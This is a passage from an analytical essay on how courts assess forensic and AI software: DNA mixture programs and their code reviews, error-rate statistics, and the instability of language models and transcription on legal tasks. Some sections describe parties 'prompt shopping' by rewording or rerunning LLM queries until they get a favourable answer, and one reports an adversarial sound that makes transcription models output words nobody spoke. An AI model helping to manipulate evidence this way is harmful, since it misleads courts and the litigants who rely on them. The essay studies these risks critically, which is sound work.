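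The ratio compares how probable the peaks are if the defendant contributed with how probable they are if someone else did. If 1,000 other people could equally well have left the DNA, then even with a ratio of 100 the odds are ten to one against the defendant being the source. Judges can confuse the ratio with these odds. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), in which the Appellate Division of the same court opened DNA software to defence inspection, describes the ratio as comparing the probability that the defendant contributed with the probability that someone else did.

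### The Alcotest breath machine

The earliest of these reviews concerned the Alcotest 7110, which measures alcohol in a driver's breath. Drivers in New Jersey challenged its reliability, and the state Supreme Court ordered the maker, Draeger, to disclose the source code for independent review, then ruled on the results in *State v. Chun* (2008). The clearest fault was that the program had not set aside enough memory for a third breath sample, so it could report a wrong result when police took one. Reviewers also criticised how the program corrected for an ageing sensor.

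The court kept the machine in use, required a correction for the third-sample fault and ordered more frequent recalibration. The fault affected an identifiable group of drivers, and a study in which every subject gave the usual two samples would have missed it.

Later advocates made stronger claims about what these reviews had found. In *Pickett*, the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the court that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a year, and offered this as evidence of faulty software. Heimdahl also testified for the defence in *Caneiro*, where the judge found his account of the breath tests inaccurate. The New Jersey litigation concerned how police had calibrated the machines.

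### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner developed its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in over 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017, according to Abebe and colleagues. In *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun case, defence lawyers subpoenaed the code, and the judge refused the medical examiner's request to block the subpoena. In 2016 Nathan Adams, a systems engineer, read the code for the defence under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it.

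Adams found coding errors, and the program did not carry out the method the office had used in its validation studies. An undisclosed function dropped a locus from the calculation when the alleles seen there accounted for about 97% or more of those in the population. It did this by assigning the locus a ratio of 1, so that the locus counted for neither side.

A locus with nearly every common allele provides little information about who contributed, which may be why the developers thought the function harmless. But it can still count against the hypothesis that the defendant contributed. Suppose the other loci give a combined ratio of 50 and this one gives 0.1. The correct total is 5, but the program leaves out this locus and reports 50. Heimdahl and Matthews told the Appellate Division that the function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

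Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence against Johnson. The medical examiner replaced FST with STRmix in 2017. The office said it needed a program that suited newer DNA kits, while the Appellate Division attributed the change to the code review. Both may have contributed. In October 2017, the judge unsealed the code at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that a trial judge should have conducted a hearing before admitting FST results. The court wanted support from scientists with no professional interest in the tool's acceptance.

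A reviewer could read all of FST's code without noticing that a population was missing from its test samples. A poster by Abebe and colleagues describes the case of Mayer Herskovic, a Hasidic man from Williamsburg, Brooklyn, who was convicted of a violent assault. The DNA analyzed with FST was the only physical evidence linking him to the crime, and nobody had tested the program on a population as genetically insulated as his. Because members of such a group share more alleles, an innocent member is more likely to resemble the true source. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2018.

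### STRmix: faults that users found

In 2015, news reports said that a coding fault in STRmix had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia. Heimdahl and Matthews repeated the figure in *Pickett*. They said that the laboratory had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of the cases, and that a source code review had exposed at least 13 faults. The Appellate Division accepted that STRmix's makers had to reveal their code in 2015 and that analysts then found the errors.

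The makers objected within two weeks, complaining in *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett* (STRmix, 2021) that several of the briefs supporting Pickett contained false information about the program. The judge in *Caneiro*, who heard twelve days of testimony and argument, largely took the makers' side. Buckleton testified that users had found every known miscode (the makers' term for such faults) by running the program. Steven Myers, a California criminologist, found three by redoing each calculation in a spreadsheet. Buckleton described the faults as minor and said he knew of none that had affected a criminal proceeding.

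*Caneiro* is the better authority on how the faults came to light, because the witnesses there faced cross-examination, while the *Pickett* court relied on briefs. But Buckleton has an obvious interest in calling the faults minor. A laboratory can also reissue a ratio without changing the verdict, so the makers and their critics may be counting different things.

The defence in *Caneiro* inspected the code twice, both times under protective orders. In November 2022 Adams had three days with version 2.5.11. He could not build a working program from the code, so he never ran it, and he could not confirm that it was the code used in the case. In May 2024 the defence experts examined version 2.8.0. One of them, the computer scientist Paul Martin, reviewed both versions and thought them professional and well written. He noted that the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large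 for the memory allotted to them. The defence conceded that its experts had found no bugs in either version.

That is weaker evidence for STRmix than it sounds. Martin said he had "surfed across" the code, reading only some parts closely, and was not looking for bugs because the defence had hired him for a more limited task. Heimdahl criticised the documentation without examining the program in depth. The judge gave Adams's opinion little weight and faulted him for not asking the makers for help when he got stuck. The judge also wrote that passing a code review cannot conclusively demonstrate reliability. He admitted the evidence in March 2025, relying more on the volume of testing with known samples.

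The defence experts had wanted a stricter standard, arguing that STRmix is safety-critical, like an aircraft's controls, because an error could deprive someone of their liberty. IEEE 1012, a voluntary engineering standard, requires software in the most critical class to be checked by people who are technically, managerially and financially independent of its developers. The judge disagreed with the experts, reasoning that a brake failure causes harm at once, while an expert must explain a STRmix result to jurors after the defence has had a chance to challenge it.

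His reasoning holds only when the defence can find the error. A lawyer cannot cross-examine a witness about a fault that nobody has noticed, and a defendant who pleads guilty never gets to cross-examine anyone. But the judge had a practical point, because STRmix writes out each step of its calculations, so an expert can check a result by hand, as Myers did, without seeing the code.

### TrueAllele and *State v. Pickett*

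In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a girl. Officers retraced the path of a suspect, Corey Pickett, and found a revolver and a ski mask. Conventional analysis linked him to DNA on the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program also linked him to the revolver.

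New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted it. Mark Perlin, co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, bug reports and development records. Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret and irrelevant to the case. He said it had about 170,000 lines, which would take a person about eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

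Cybergenetics nevertheless offered an inspection on these terms:

- Only an expert hired by the defence could see the code, at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and video recording.
- The expert could make notes only by hand and had to surrender them. The company later dropped the demand to surrender them.
- The expert could not have any commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product.
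- A breach would bring an automatic penalty of $1,000,000.

Adams, again the defence expert, objected that he could not run the program or consult colleagues by email. Perlin's own estimate of the reading time supports this objection, since nobody can audit 170,000 lines of code in a supervised room with a pen. Adams also doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The ban on research interests would have excluded many of the people best qualified to compare TrueAllele with its rivals.

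The trial judge sided with the prosecution. Other state courts had also protected the code as a trade secret, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. In February 2021 the Appellate Division reversed the trial judge's decision, holding that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code and development records of novel DNA software under a protective order. The judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis (including any expert support), how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The state's attorney general had conceded at oral argument that disclosure would not harm the prosecution.

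The defence argued against relying on published studies. Upturn (2020), a group that campaigns for fairness in how institutions use technology, argued in its brief that nobody outside the company had ever reviewed the code. It also said that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecution cited, and that a later change can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have caught. Heimdahl and Matthews argued that in a program of this type, a small change in the input can send the calculation down a different branch, so correct answers on the test samples don't guarantee a correct answer on the next one.

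Thirteen days after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reproduces part of the argument). They also took the dispute to the state Supreme Court. The ruling has lasted, and the judge in *Caneiro* still treated it as the authority on code review in 2025. No findings from a review of TrueAllele's code by Pickett's own experts appear to be public. So far, the defendants known to have benefited from the ruling faced other software. One was Caneiro, and the experts in his case found nothing wrong.

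### Two programs and one sample in *People v. Hillary*

The problem with the DNA evidence in the 2016 prosecution of Oral Nicholas Hillary, for the murder of a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York, could be seen without source code. Investigators first sent data from a tiny amount of DNA found under the boy's fingernails to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result. The prosecution then turned to another program, STRmix, whose result favoured its case. The judge excluded that result because the state police laboratory had not validated STRmix, and later acquitted Hillary in a trial without a jury.

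Hillary's lawyers could point to the disagreement because they knew about both results. If a prosecutor had consulted two vendors and disclosed only the result that favoured the prosecution, the defence would have seen a single large number from a validated program. A code review would not have revealed the disagreement, because two programs can each be free of bugs and still make different assumptions about faint peaks. The acquittal does not show that STRmix was wrong, since the judge never heard its result as trial evidence.

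### Who tested the software first?

The makers mainly respond that the programs have passed more testing than almost any other forensic method. Most of the published tests have authors with a stake in the outcome, including the seven TrueAllele studies that Perlin co-authored. In *Pickett*, Heimdahl and Matthews said that 35 of the 36 studies the prosecution produced involved current or former Cybergenetics employees or law enforcement agencies. For STRmix, the Superior Court counted 95 articles written or co-written by at least one of three principal developers, and 17 by none of them.

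The judge in *Caneiro* was not troubled by this. He reasoned that journal reviewers assess papers without knowing who wrote them, and that laboratory analysts gain nothing if software they did not choose performs well. The second reason is less convincing for some laboratories, such as the DNA laboratory of the Union County Prosecutor's Office, a STRmix user that prosecutors cited in the same case. It is also hard to hide who wrote a STRmix study from a reviewer in such a small field.

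The size of the tests can also mislead. The study that pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories included about 20 million comparisons with people who had not contributed DNA, and Buckleton put the total for STRmix since its creation at 9 billion. Most of these people are random profiles generated by computer, about 7,000 for each mixture in the pooled study. Comparing a mixture with them is a good way to estimate how often an unrelated stranger would match by chance, but it shows little about how the software would perform on a new kind of mixture. The pooled study also drew its simulated people from Caucasian allele frequencies, so it would not have answered the question in Herskovic's case.

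Laboratories also build validation samples to resemble their casework rather than to make the program fail. That may be enough for DNA, because a suspect has little control over the peaks in a profile, but phones are different. In 2021 the messaging service Signal reported that a phone's contents could compromise the Cellebrite software police use to extract its data.

### What the makers say about access

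Perlin defended keeping the code secret by saying that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for the code. The Appellate Division agreed that the code was a trade secret, but noted that civil courts have long handled such secrets with protective orders. An Illinois court had already used one for STRmix.

Perlin also pointed out that Cybergenetics lets people test TrueAllele online without buying it. Some critics underrate this offer. Abebe and colleagues explain that an expert who reads code without running it may learn little about error rates, and they want the defence to have an executable copy and to choose the test cases. In 2016, a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics advised that courts would learn little from examining source code and that thorough validation should expose coding errors. It still recommended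 that vendors make the code available when the legal system asks for it. Michael Coble, who chaired the commission, later testified for the prosecution in *Caneiro*.

Experience so far partly supports the commission's view. According to Buckleton, users found every known STRmix miscode by running the program. But Adams found FST's hidden function by reading its code, after analysts had run the program on real cases for years. This may be because STRmix prints its working, so an outsider such as Myers can recalculate it, while FST's users did not know that one of its steps existed. Access to code is probably most useful when a program's output doesn't show how it reached its result.

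Confidentiality terms also keep one defendant's discoveries from helping the next. In *Caneiro*, Adams suggested he knew of flaws from earlier STRmix reviews but said agreements prevented him from describing them. The judge counted it against him that he could not substantiate them. The agreements either hid real flaws from the court or let Adams hint at nonexistent ones without having to prove anything.

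The same case gives some support to the complaint that defendants bring these challenges to cause delay. When prosecutors said they were ready for trial in August 2022, defence counsel expected the code review to take a day. The experts' reports took two more years, and the hearing began in November 2024. The defence did not cause all of the delay, because in 2023 the state Supreme Court changed the test for expert evidence, and prosecutors then added results from a second version of STRmix, which needed its own review. A court could shorten the process by setting a deadline and requiring the software's maker to supply a working copy on the first day.

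### NIST's final review

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final review of the field, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, after three years of revisions. In it, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) conclude that software of this kind is the best available tool for such samples, but that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any sample. Laboratories assign a ratio rather than measure it, and two competent analysts may assign different ratios to the same evidence because they use different protocols, models or assumptions. Studies over two decades have found that laboratories can produce a wide range of results from the same mixture.

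Errors in the likelihood ratios that DNA software reports are harder for either side to prove than errors in breath tests. A chemist can check a breath machine with a sample containing a known amount of alcohol. A laboratory that prepares a test DNA mixture knows who contributed, so it can check whether a ratio correctly supports or opposes the claim that a person contributed, but it has no reference value for whether the ratio should be 5,000 or 500,000. A party can therefore shop for a larger ratio to influence a jury, and no one can prove that ratio false.

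Butler and colleagues also refuse to apply a general statement of reliability to a particular case, because too many variables affect each mixture. They want public data on how the method performs on known samples of similar complexity. Several laboratories had responded to NIST's draft by inviting its scientists to review their validation studies privately, as accreditation bodies do. NIST declined, and its scientists wrote that a private review would only require people to trust NIST instead of the laboratory, while anyone could check published data.

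## What does a low error rate promise when someone is looking for the errors?

The caution that NIST's scientists showed about single DNA mixtures applies to any published error rate, because the rate describes the cases in a study and a court has to decide a case outside it. The rate is a fair guide if that case is like a random draw from the study's population, but a poor one if a party chose the input, the setting or the run because of the answer it would give.

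### One rate, many kinds of case

Abebe and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. No defendant actually faces a 1% risk of error, because the program is certain to be either right or wrong about each mixture. But 1% is the best estimate for any one defendant while nobody knows which mixtures the program gets wrong. Suppose an expert then discovers that these are the mixtures with five contributors. A prosecutor with a five-person mixture could still truthfully cite 99% accuracy, even though the program would be wrong about that mixture.

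A study's size also limits what it can show. Suppose a tester draws 300 cases at random and the tool gets all of them right. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The shortcut for n trials without an error is called the rule of three:

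upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

It takes 3,000 trials without an error to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the population of interest. STRmix's pooled study reused each mixture thousands of times, so its 20 million comparisons amount to something closer to 2,825 trials of how the program handles a new mixture.

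### A party that keeps trying

Now suppose that a party can try many versions of an input and needs only one to fail. If each version fails independently with probability p, then for k tries:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Failure rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
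| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The 95% in the top row comes from the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A tool that passed 300 trials without an error may still fail 1% of the time, and at that rate an opponent with 300 tries will probably find a failure. If a certifier wants 95% confidence that an opponent with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of finding a failure, the failure rate must be below about 0.05%, which takes nearly 6,000 trials without an error to show. Meeting this standard takes about sixty times as many error-free trials as the opponent has tries.

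The formula is only a rough guide, because failures tend to cluster. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two AI judges changed their verdict when asked again which of the same two answers was better. Across 29 non-legal tasks, about 14% of verdicts would change on a rerun, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. On many questions the verdict never changed, while on others it was close to a coin toss.

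Suppose that 28% of questions are coin tosses and the other 72% always get the same answer, which also averages 14%. The formula predicts that ten tries will produce both answers on 78% of questions, but they will do so on only 28%. Most litigants would therefore gain nothing by trying repeatedly, while the rest would usually succeed within two or three tries.

A party that understands the tool can find an error in fewer tries than the formula predicts, because it need not try versions at random. An expert who knows that a faint peak favours the other side will choose a threshold that removes it. Some tools allow few tries, though, because a party cannot submit 300 versions of the same bloodstain.

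### Robust adversarial testing

Abebe and colleagues propose that the defence should choose the kinds of case on which a tool has to perform well. They call this robust adversarial testing, and it has four components:

- The tool, A, turns an input into an output. For DNA software, the input is the crime-scene profile together with the defendant's, and the output is a likelihood ratio.
- A distribution, Q, is a population of inputs, such as all two-person mixtures. In practice a set of test samples stands in for it.
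- The family, F, is the list of distributions that the defence considers relevant to the defendant.
- The function check(A, Q) measures how well A performs on Q and returns Pass or Fail. It might return Pass only if the false positive rate is below 1%.

A passes the test if check(A, Q) = Pass for every distribution Q in the family F. A good result on one distribution cannot make up for a bad result on another, so by choosing F the defence in effect selects the distribution in it on which A does worst.

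Suppose a sample contains DNA from two people, 100 to 200 picograms of it (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). One person probably left two to four times as much as the other, and the laboratory used a particular manufacturer's equipment. The defence could choose a family of three distributions:

- Q1 covers two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA.
- Q2 covers two-person mixtures that laboratories analysed with that manufacturer's equipment.
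- Q3 covers two-person mixtures with a contributor ratio between 2:1 and 4:1.

Each is closer to the defendant's sample than a general study would be. Suppose a program makes 15 errors on 3,000 two-person mixtures, an error rate of 0.5%. If 6 of those errors are among the 150 mixtures in Q1, the error rate there is 4%. With a maximum allowed error rate of 1%, the program would pass the general study and fail robust adversarial testing.

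The defence would put this into practice in three steps:

1. It determines the data universe, which would ideally be a database of every possible input with its true answer. In practice it would pool the data from existing validation studies. One public collection, PROVEDIt, has several hundred mixtures of two, three and four people.
2. It chooses the family by listing features of the defendant's sample and collecting the test samples that match. If the sample has 100 picograms of DNA, the matching samples might have 95 to 105. The defence repeats this for other features and for combinations of them.
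3. It chooses the check, meaning both the measure and the pass mark. Abebe and colleagues want scientists in the field to guide this choice, so that the standard rises as tools improve. If a field has no accepted measure for a task, such as scoring a person's "latent criminality" from a photograph, the defence can challenge the tool on that ground alone.

Under the proposal, a program fails if any subgroup in the family has too little data to measure the program's error rate with confidence. New York's DNA program would therefore have failed if Mayer Herskovic's lawyers had added DNA mixtures from his community to the family.

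That rule places the burden on the side that offers the evidence, which seems right in a criminal case, but the defence can abuse it. Suppose a database has 400 mixtures and one in five matches the defendant's sample on each of three unrelated features. Only about three mixtures will match on all three. Even if the program gets those three right, its error rate on such mixtures could be as high as 63%. With enough features every sample is unique, so a lawyer can always define a subgroup with no data.

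The defence could also build a family around an input that it already knows the tool gets wrong. Abebe and colleagues would prevent this through the rule that evidence must be relevant, which lets a judge exclude a test on inputs unlike the defendant's. This is harder when the known failure does resemble the defendant's sample. The prosecution will argue that the failure is a rare exception, and the defence will argue that it is exactly the kind of error that matters. The proposal doesn't settle which side should prevail, but a judge could at least ask whether the defence took the features that define the family from the case file or chose them after seeing the results.

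A large family is also hard to test against. NIST's draft review identified more than 20 factors that affect DNA software. Twenty factors make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and no vendor could validate a program on all of them. Abebe and colleagues accept that no statistical software would pass if the family were too large or too specific. They let the number of factors depend on the context.

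Even a sensible family of groups gives only average error rates, though for narrower groups than before. Few defence lawyers could run such tests themselves, so Abebe and colleagues suggest that academics build ready-made testing tools and sign general affidavits about known weaknesses, and that governments pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices.

### Too many tests

The requirement to pass every test also gives a party a way to discredit a sound tool. Suppose the defence checks a good program on 20 separate subgroups, and each check has a 5% chance of failing it by bad luck. The chance of at least one false failure is:

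1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

With 190 independent pairs of factors, a false failure is almost certain. The defence expert can then accurately testify that the program made too many errors on a certain kind of two-person mixture. Unless the expert mentions the other 19 checks, jurors can't know that they should expect one bad result in 20 from a good program.

The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of a false failure by the number of tests. With 20 subgroups, each test is allowed a 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25% chance of a false failure. The chance of at least one false failure is then at most 5%, even when the subgroups overlap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

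This correction makes real faults harder to find. Suppose the acceptable false positive rate is 1% and each subgroup has 300 comparisons, so a program that just meets the standard makes about 3 errors per subgroup. Without the correction, a program fails a subgroup if it makes 7 errors there. With the correction, it fails at 10. A program whose true rate in one subgroup is 3% would fail there about 80% of the time without the correction, but only about 41% of the time with it. A vendor therefore gains from a long list of tests, because it can add irrelevant subgroups that the program is sure to pass, and the correction then makes the relevant ones easier to pass.

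A second sample is usually a better remedy. The tester can use the ordinary 5% standard, then repeat any failed check on 300 fresh comparisons. A sound program will fail both checks on the same subgroup only about 0.25% of the time, so this method is as strict as the correction. The program with a 3% rate will fail both about 64% of the time. The retest needs 300 more comparisons for each subgroup that failed, which is easy if the software compares computer-generated profiles but hard if a laboratory has to prepare new mixtures.

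Whether any correction is needed depends on who has the burden of proof. In these examples the program passes unless the data show that it is bad. The court could instead require the vendor to show, with 95% confidence, that the program is good enough in each subgroup. A program that is bad in one subgroup would then have at most a 5% chance of passing there, however many other subgroups it must pass, so the defendant needs no correction. This rule is harder on the vendor, since a sound program tested on modest samples will often fail in at least one subgroup. Abebe and colleagues are closer to this version because they treat missing data as a failure.

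### Models that change their answers

With a language model, a party may not even have to change the input. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports a test of three models on 500 questions drawn from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. Each question had three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. An AI model wrote the summaries and changed the names, so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise the cases. Each model received each question 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting (called temperature) at zero.

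Claude 3.5 gave different winners on different runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received, though its temperature was fixed at 1. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments.

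These figures are probably too low. If a model gives the same answer 20 times, the exact version of the rule of three shows only that the opposite answer comes up in less than about 14% of runs. Some of the questions that looked stable would have produced both answers in 100 runs. The questions were also chosen to be hard, and judges had disagreed about every one, so the results are weak evidence about routine disputes. But parties are most likely to consult a model about close questions.

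All four of these models are now old, and newer ones seem steadier. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested AI judges on a non-legal task, grading other models' answers. For 16 judges, including models from 2026, agreement between repeated runs averaged 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on another (1 is perfect agreement). In *Judge AI* (2026), language models decided cases that human judges had decided under nearly the same experimental conditions. Newer models almost always affirmed the lower court when precedent required it, but varied more when precedent required reversal. A party defending a judgment that should be reversed would therefore have a reason to run the model again.

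### Different words, different answers

Changing the wording gives a party more room than rerunning the same prompt. In *Famiglio*, a Florida divorce case, the spouses disputed a prenuptial agreement that counted the length of the marriage up to the date when either of them filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman asked an OpenAI model, which favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1.

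*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) repeated the experiment on a later version of the model, which favoured the first filing by more than 2 to 1. Its answer also depended on small details of phrasing. When the blank was in "the ___ filing", the word "first" was twice as likely as "second", but in "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". When the question was multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91%, whichever filing option A was.

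A result from one contract might be a fluke, but a larger study found the same problem. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance cover and asked whether each policyholder was covered. They worded the question nine ways, including "yes or no", "no or yes", and whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers across the nine wordings. They warn that users with a stake in the outcome could go "prompt shopping".

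That number overstates the danger in current models. Most of the 15 were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and three of them gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too. Without the four most disruptive wordings, the answers were unanimous in a third of cases, which is still low. GPT-4, the most capable of the 15, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 scenarios. But in 133 scenarios it gave each answer to at least one wording, and a party needs only one wording that works. In a typical case the nine answers would split unevenly, but a judge who saw only the one the party chose would see a clear ruling in its favour.

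Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to wording, though its answers still did not track those of ordinary people well. Better models may therefore prevent prompt shopping and still give wrong answers. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal problems in the language of calm and then of distressed laypeople, and found that three leading models ranged from almost completely robust to significantly sensitive. A certificate based on questions that lawyers wrote may not hold for litigants who represent themselves.

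The law professor Jonathan Choi had an AI system write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the models' probabilities moved considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) defends the models, objecting that Choi did not report how often the final verdict changed. A probability that moves between 70% and 95% never changes the verdict. The objection is fair to Choi but does not apply to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme or Purushothama and colleagues, who counted verdicts. *Generative Gap Filling* also argues that courts can decide when to be sceptical because a model's uncertainty can be measured, but this works only if the person who measures the uncertainty reports it.

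Human judges are inconsistent too, but a litigant cannot put the same case to the same judge 20 times in private and keep the most favorable ruling.

### What an undisclosed rerun hides

Suppose a party asks a model whether a clause supports its reading, and the model answers yes in 90% of runs when the reading is right and in 20% of runs when it is wrong. If the party runs the model once and reports the result, a yes is useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. If the party can instead run it up to ten times and stop at the first yes, it will get a yes almost every time when its reading is right and 89% of the time when its reading is wrong. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so the yes is almost useless as evidence.

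The court sees the same page in both situations. An expert could truthfully swear that the prompt is real, that the model gave that answer, and perhaps that the published accuracy figures are correct. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare this kind of evidence to a consumer survey of one person by an interviewer who made up the questions on the spot. If the party kept trying until it got a yes, the survey is worse because it leaves out the people who said no.

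Reporting every run would solve this part of the problem. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each prompt 100 times and argued that the spread of replies is the useful evidence. They asked whether "vehicle" covers things such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard, and compared the replies with a survey of more than 2,800 people. A court could also require a majority vote across runs. If a model gives one answer in 70% of runs, that answer will win a majority of 21 runs about 97% of the time.

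Neither method controls the choice of prompt. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, criticised Engel and McAdams for trying a long series of prompts to find one that matched the survey. They were scholars with no client and a benchmark to match, whereas a litigant would look for a prompt that gave the answer it wanted. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) predicts that lawyers and judges will work backwards to a convenient prompt, as they already do when they choose among dictionary definitions. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) subtly reworded the questions that a federal judge, Kevin Newsom, had put to chatbots in two cases, and got the opposite answers.

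A court could fix the model, settings and wording in advance, which would stop the parties from shopping for a favourable answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that such arbitrary choices make the answer repeatable without making it correct. In *Famiglio*, a rule that required the wording "the date of the ___ filing" would have decided the case for the same spouse every time. The parties would then fight over the wording of the rule, but openly and probably before anyone knew which version favoured whom.

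Without such a rule, the court depends on disclosure, and Ontario's draft would require a party to disclose its prompts only if a judge asked for them. The opponent's best protection is to rerun the prompt, as the judge in *Matter of Weber* did with Copilot. If the true rate of favourable answers is 20%, then 20 reruns will produce about four, and the party that offered one will have to explain its choice. Rerunning a prompt costs far less than reviewing source code, but the same model must still be available. Grimmelmann and colleagues had to test the successor to the version that Arbel and Hoffman used, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original before they could check it.

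## Can a party make a court's transcription or translation go wrong?

A party may be able to corrupt the transcription or translation that everyone later relies on, which goes further than shopping for a prompt to choose among a model's answers. In October 2026, researchers reported that a sound of about a second, played from a loudspeaker near the microphone, could make current transcription models output words nobody had spoken. A party will rarely need to do this, because these systems already make many errors, and the side that gains from one can leave it uncorrected.

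### Errors that nobody caused

Developers usually report a word error rate. A tester compares the system's text with a careful human transcript, counts the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I), and divides by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

A transcript's error rate counts every error equally, whether or not it changes the meaning. If a suspect says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was not at home" and "I was home" both have an error rate of 25%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives this example and reports that the best system on a public leaderboard gets about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5% to 12% in spontaneous speech.

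They then tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's open transcription model, on thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents. Each man spoke for about five minutes in a quiet room with his own microphone, but about 10% of the transcript was wrong. In 59% of the errors, the system replaced one word or phrase with another, and 26.5% of these substitutions changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding like the original. A reader would struggle to notice these errors, which numbered about 210 in 65 minutes of speech, or three a minute. For example, "Bradford" became "Brazil", and "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

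Many such changes would be harmless in court. But the researchers made their reference transcript by correcting the system's output, and in early rounds they missed several errors despite their training in phonetics. They may have missed a few more.

The system also did not indicate when speech was unclear. The researchers could not make out 69 passages at all. The system produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. A party that wants an indistinct recording to contain an admission would prefer this system to a human expert, who would mark the passage as unintelligible.

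Courtroom audio can give better results. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that Ireland's Courts Service tested its transcription system on recordings from courthouses across the country. Staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors. The service gives the error rate as 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%. Poor audio caused far more errors than accents did. Police recordings are usually worse. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a Whisper-based system got 32% of words wrong on body-worn camera footage, though the sample had only 484 words.

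Whisper can also produce sentences when nobody is speaking. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on language disorders. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

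Later versions of Whisper still invent text when there is no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 87% of clips without speech. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced this to 27%. Another study found a rate of 40% for the same model on other clips, so the rate depends heavily on the test set. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer systems, including Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, on files of noise. Three of them produced text for 25% to 29% of the files, while a system trained to recognise uncertain audio did so for 4.5%. Invented lines are a particular danger in covert recordings, which often contain hours of near-silence.

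The accuracy of machine translation depends on the language. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), guidance for US state courts, cites a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into six languages. The translations were 94% accurate in Spanish, 82% in Chinese and 55% in Armenian. Today's systems are probably better, but a single accuracy figure for all languages would still hide how much worse the translations are for some litigants than for others.

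### Listeners hear what they have read

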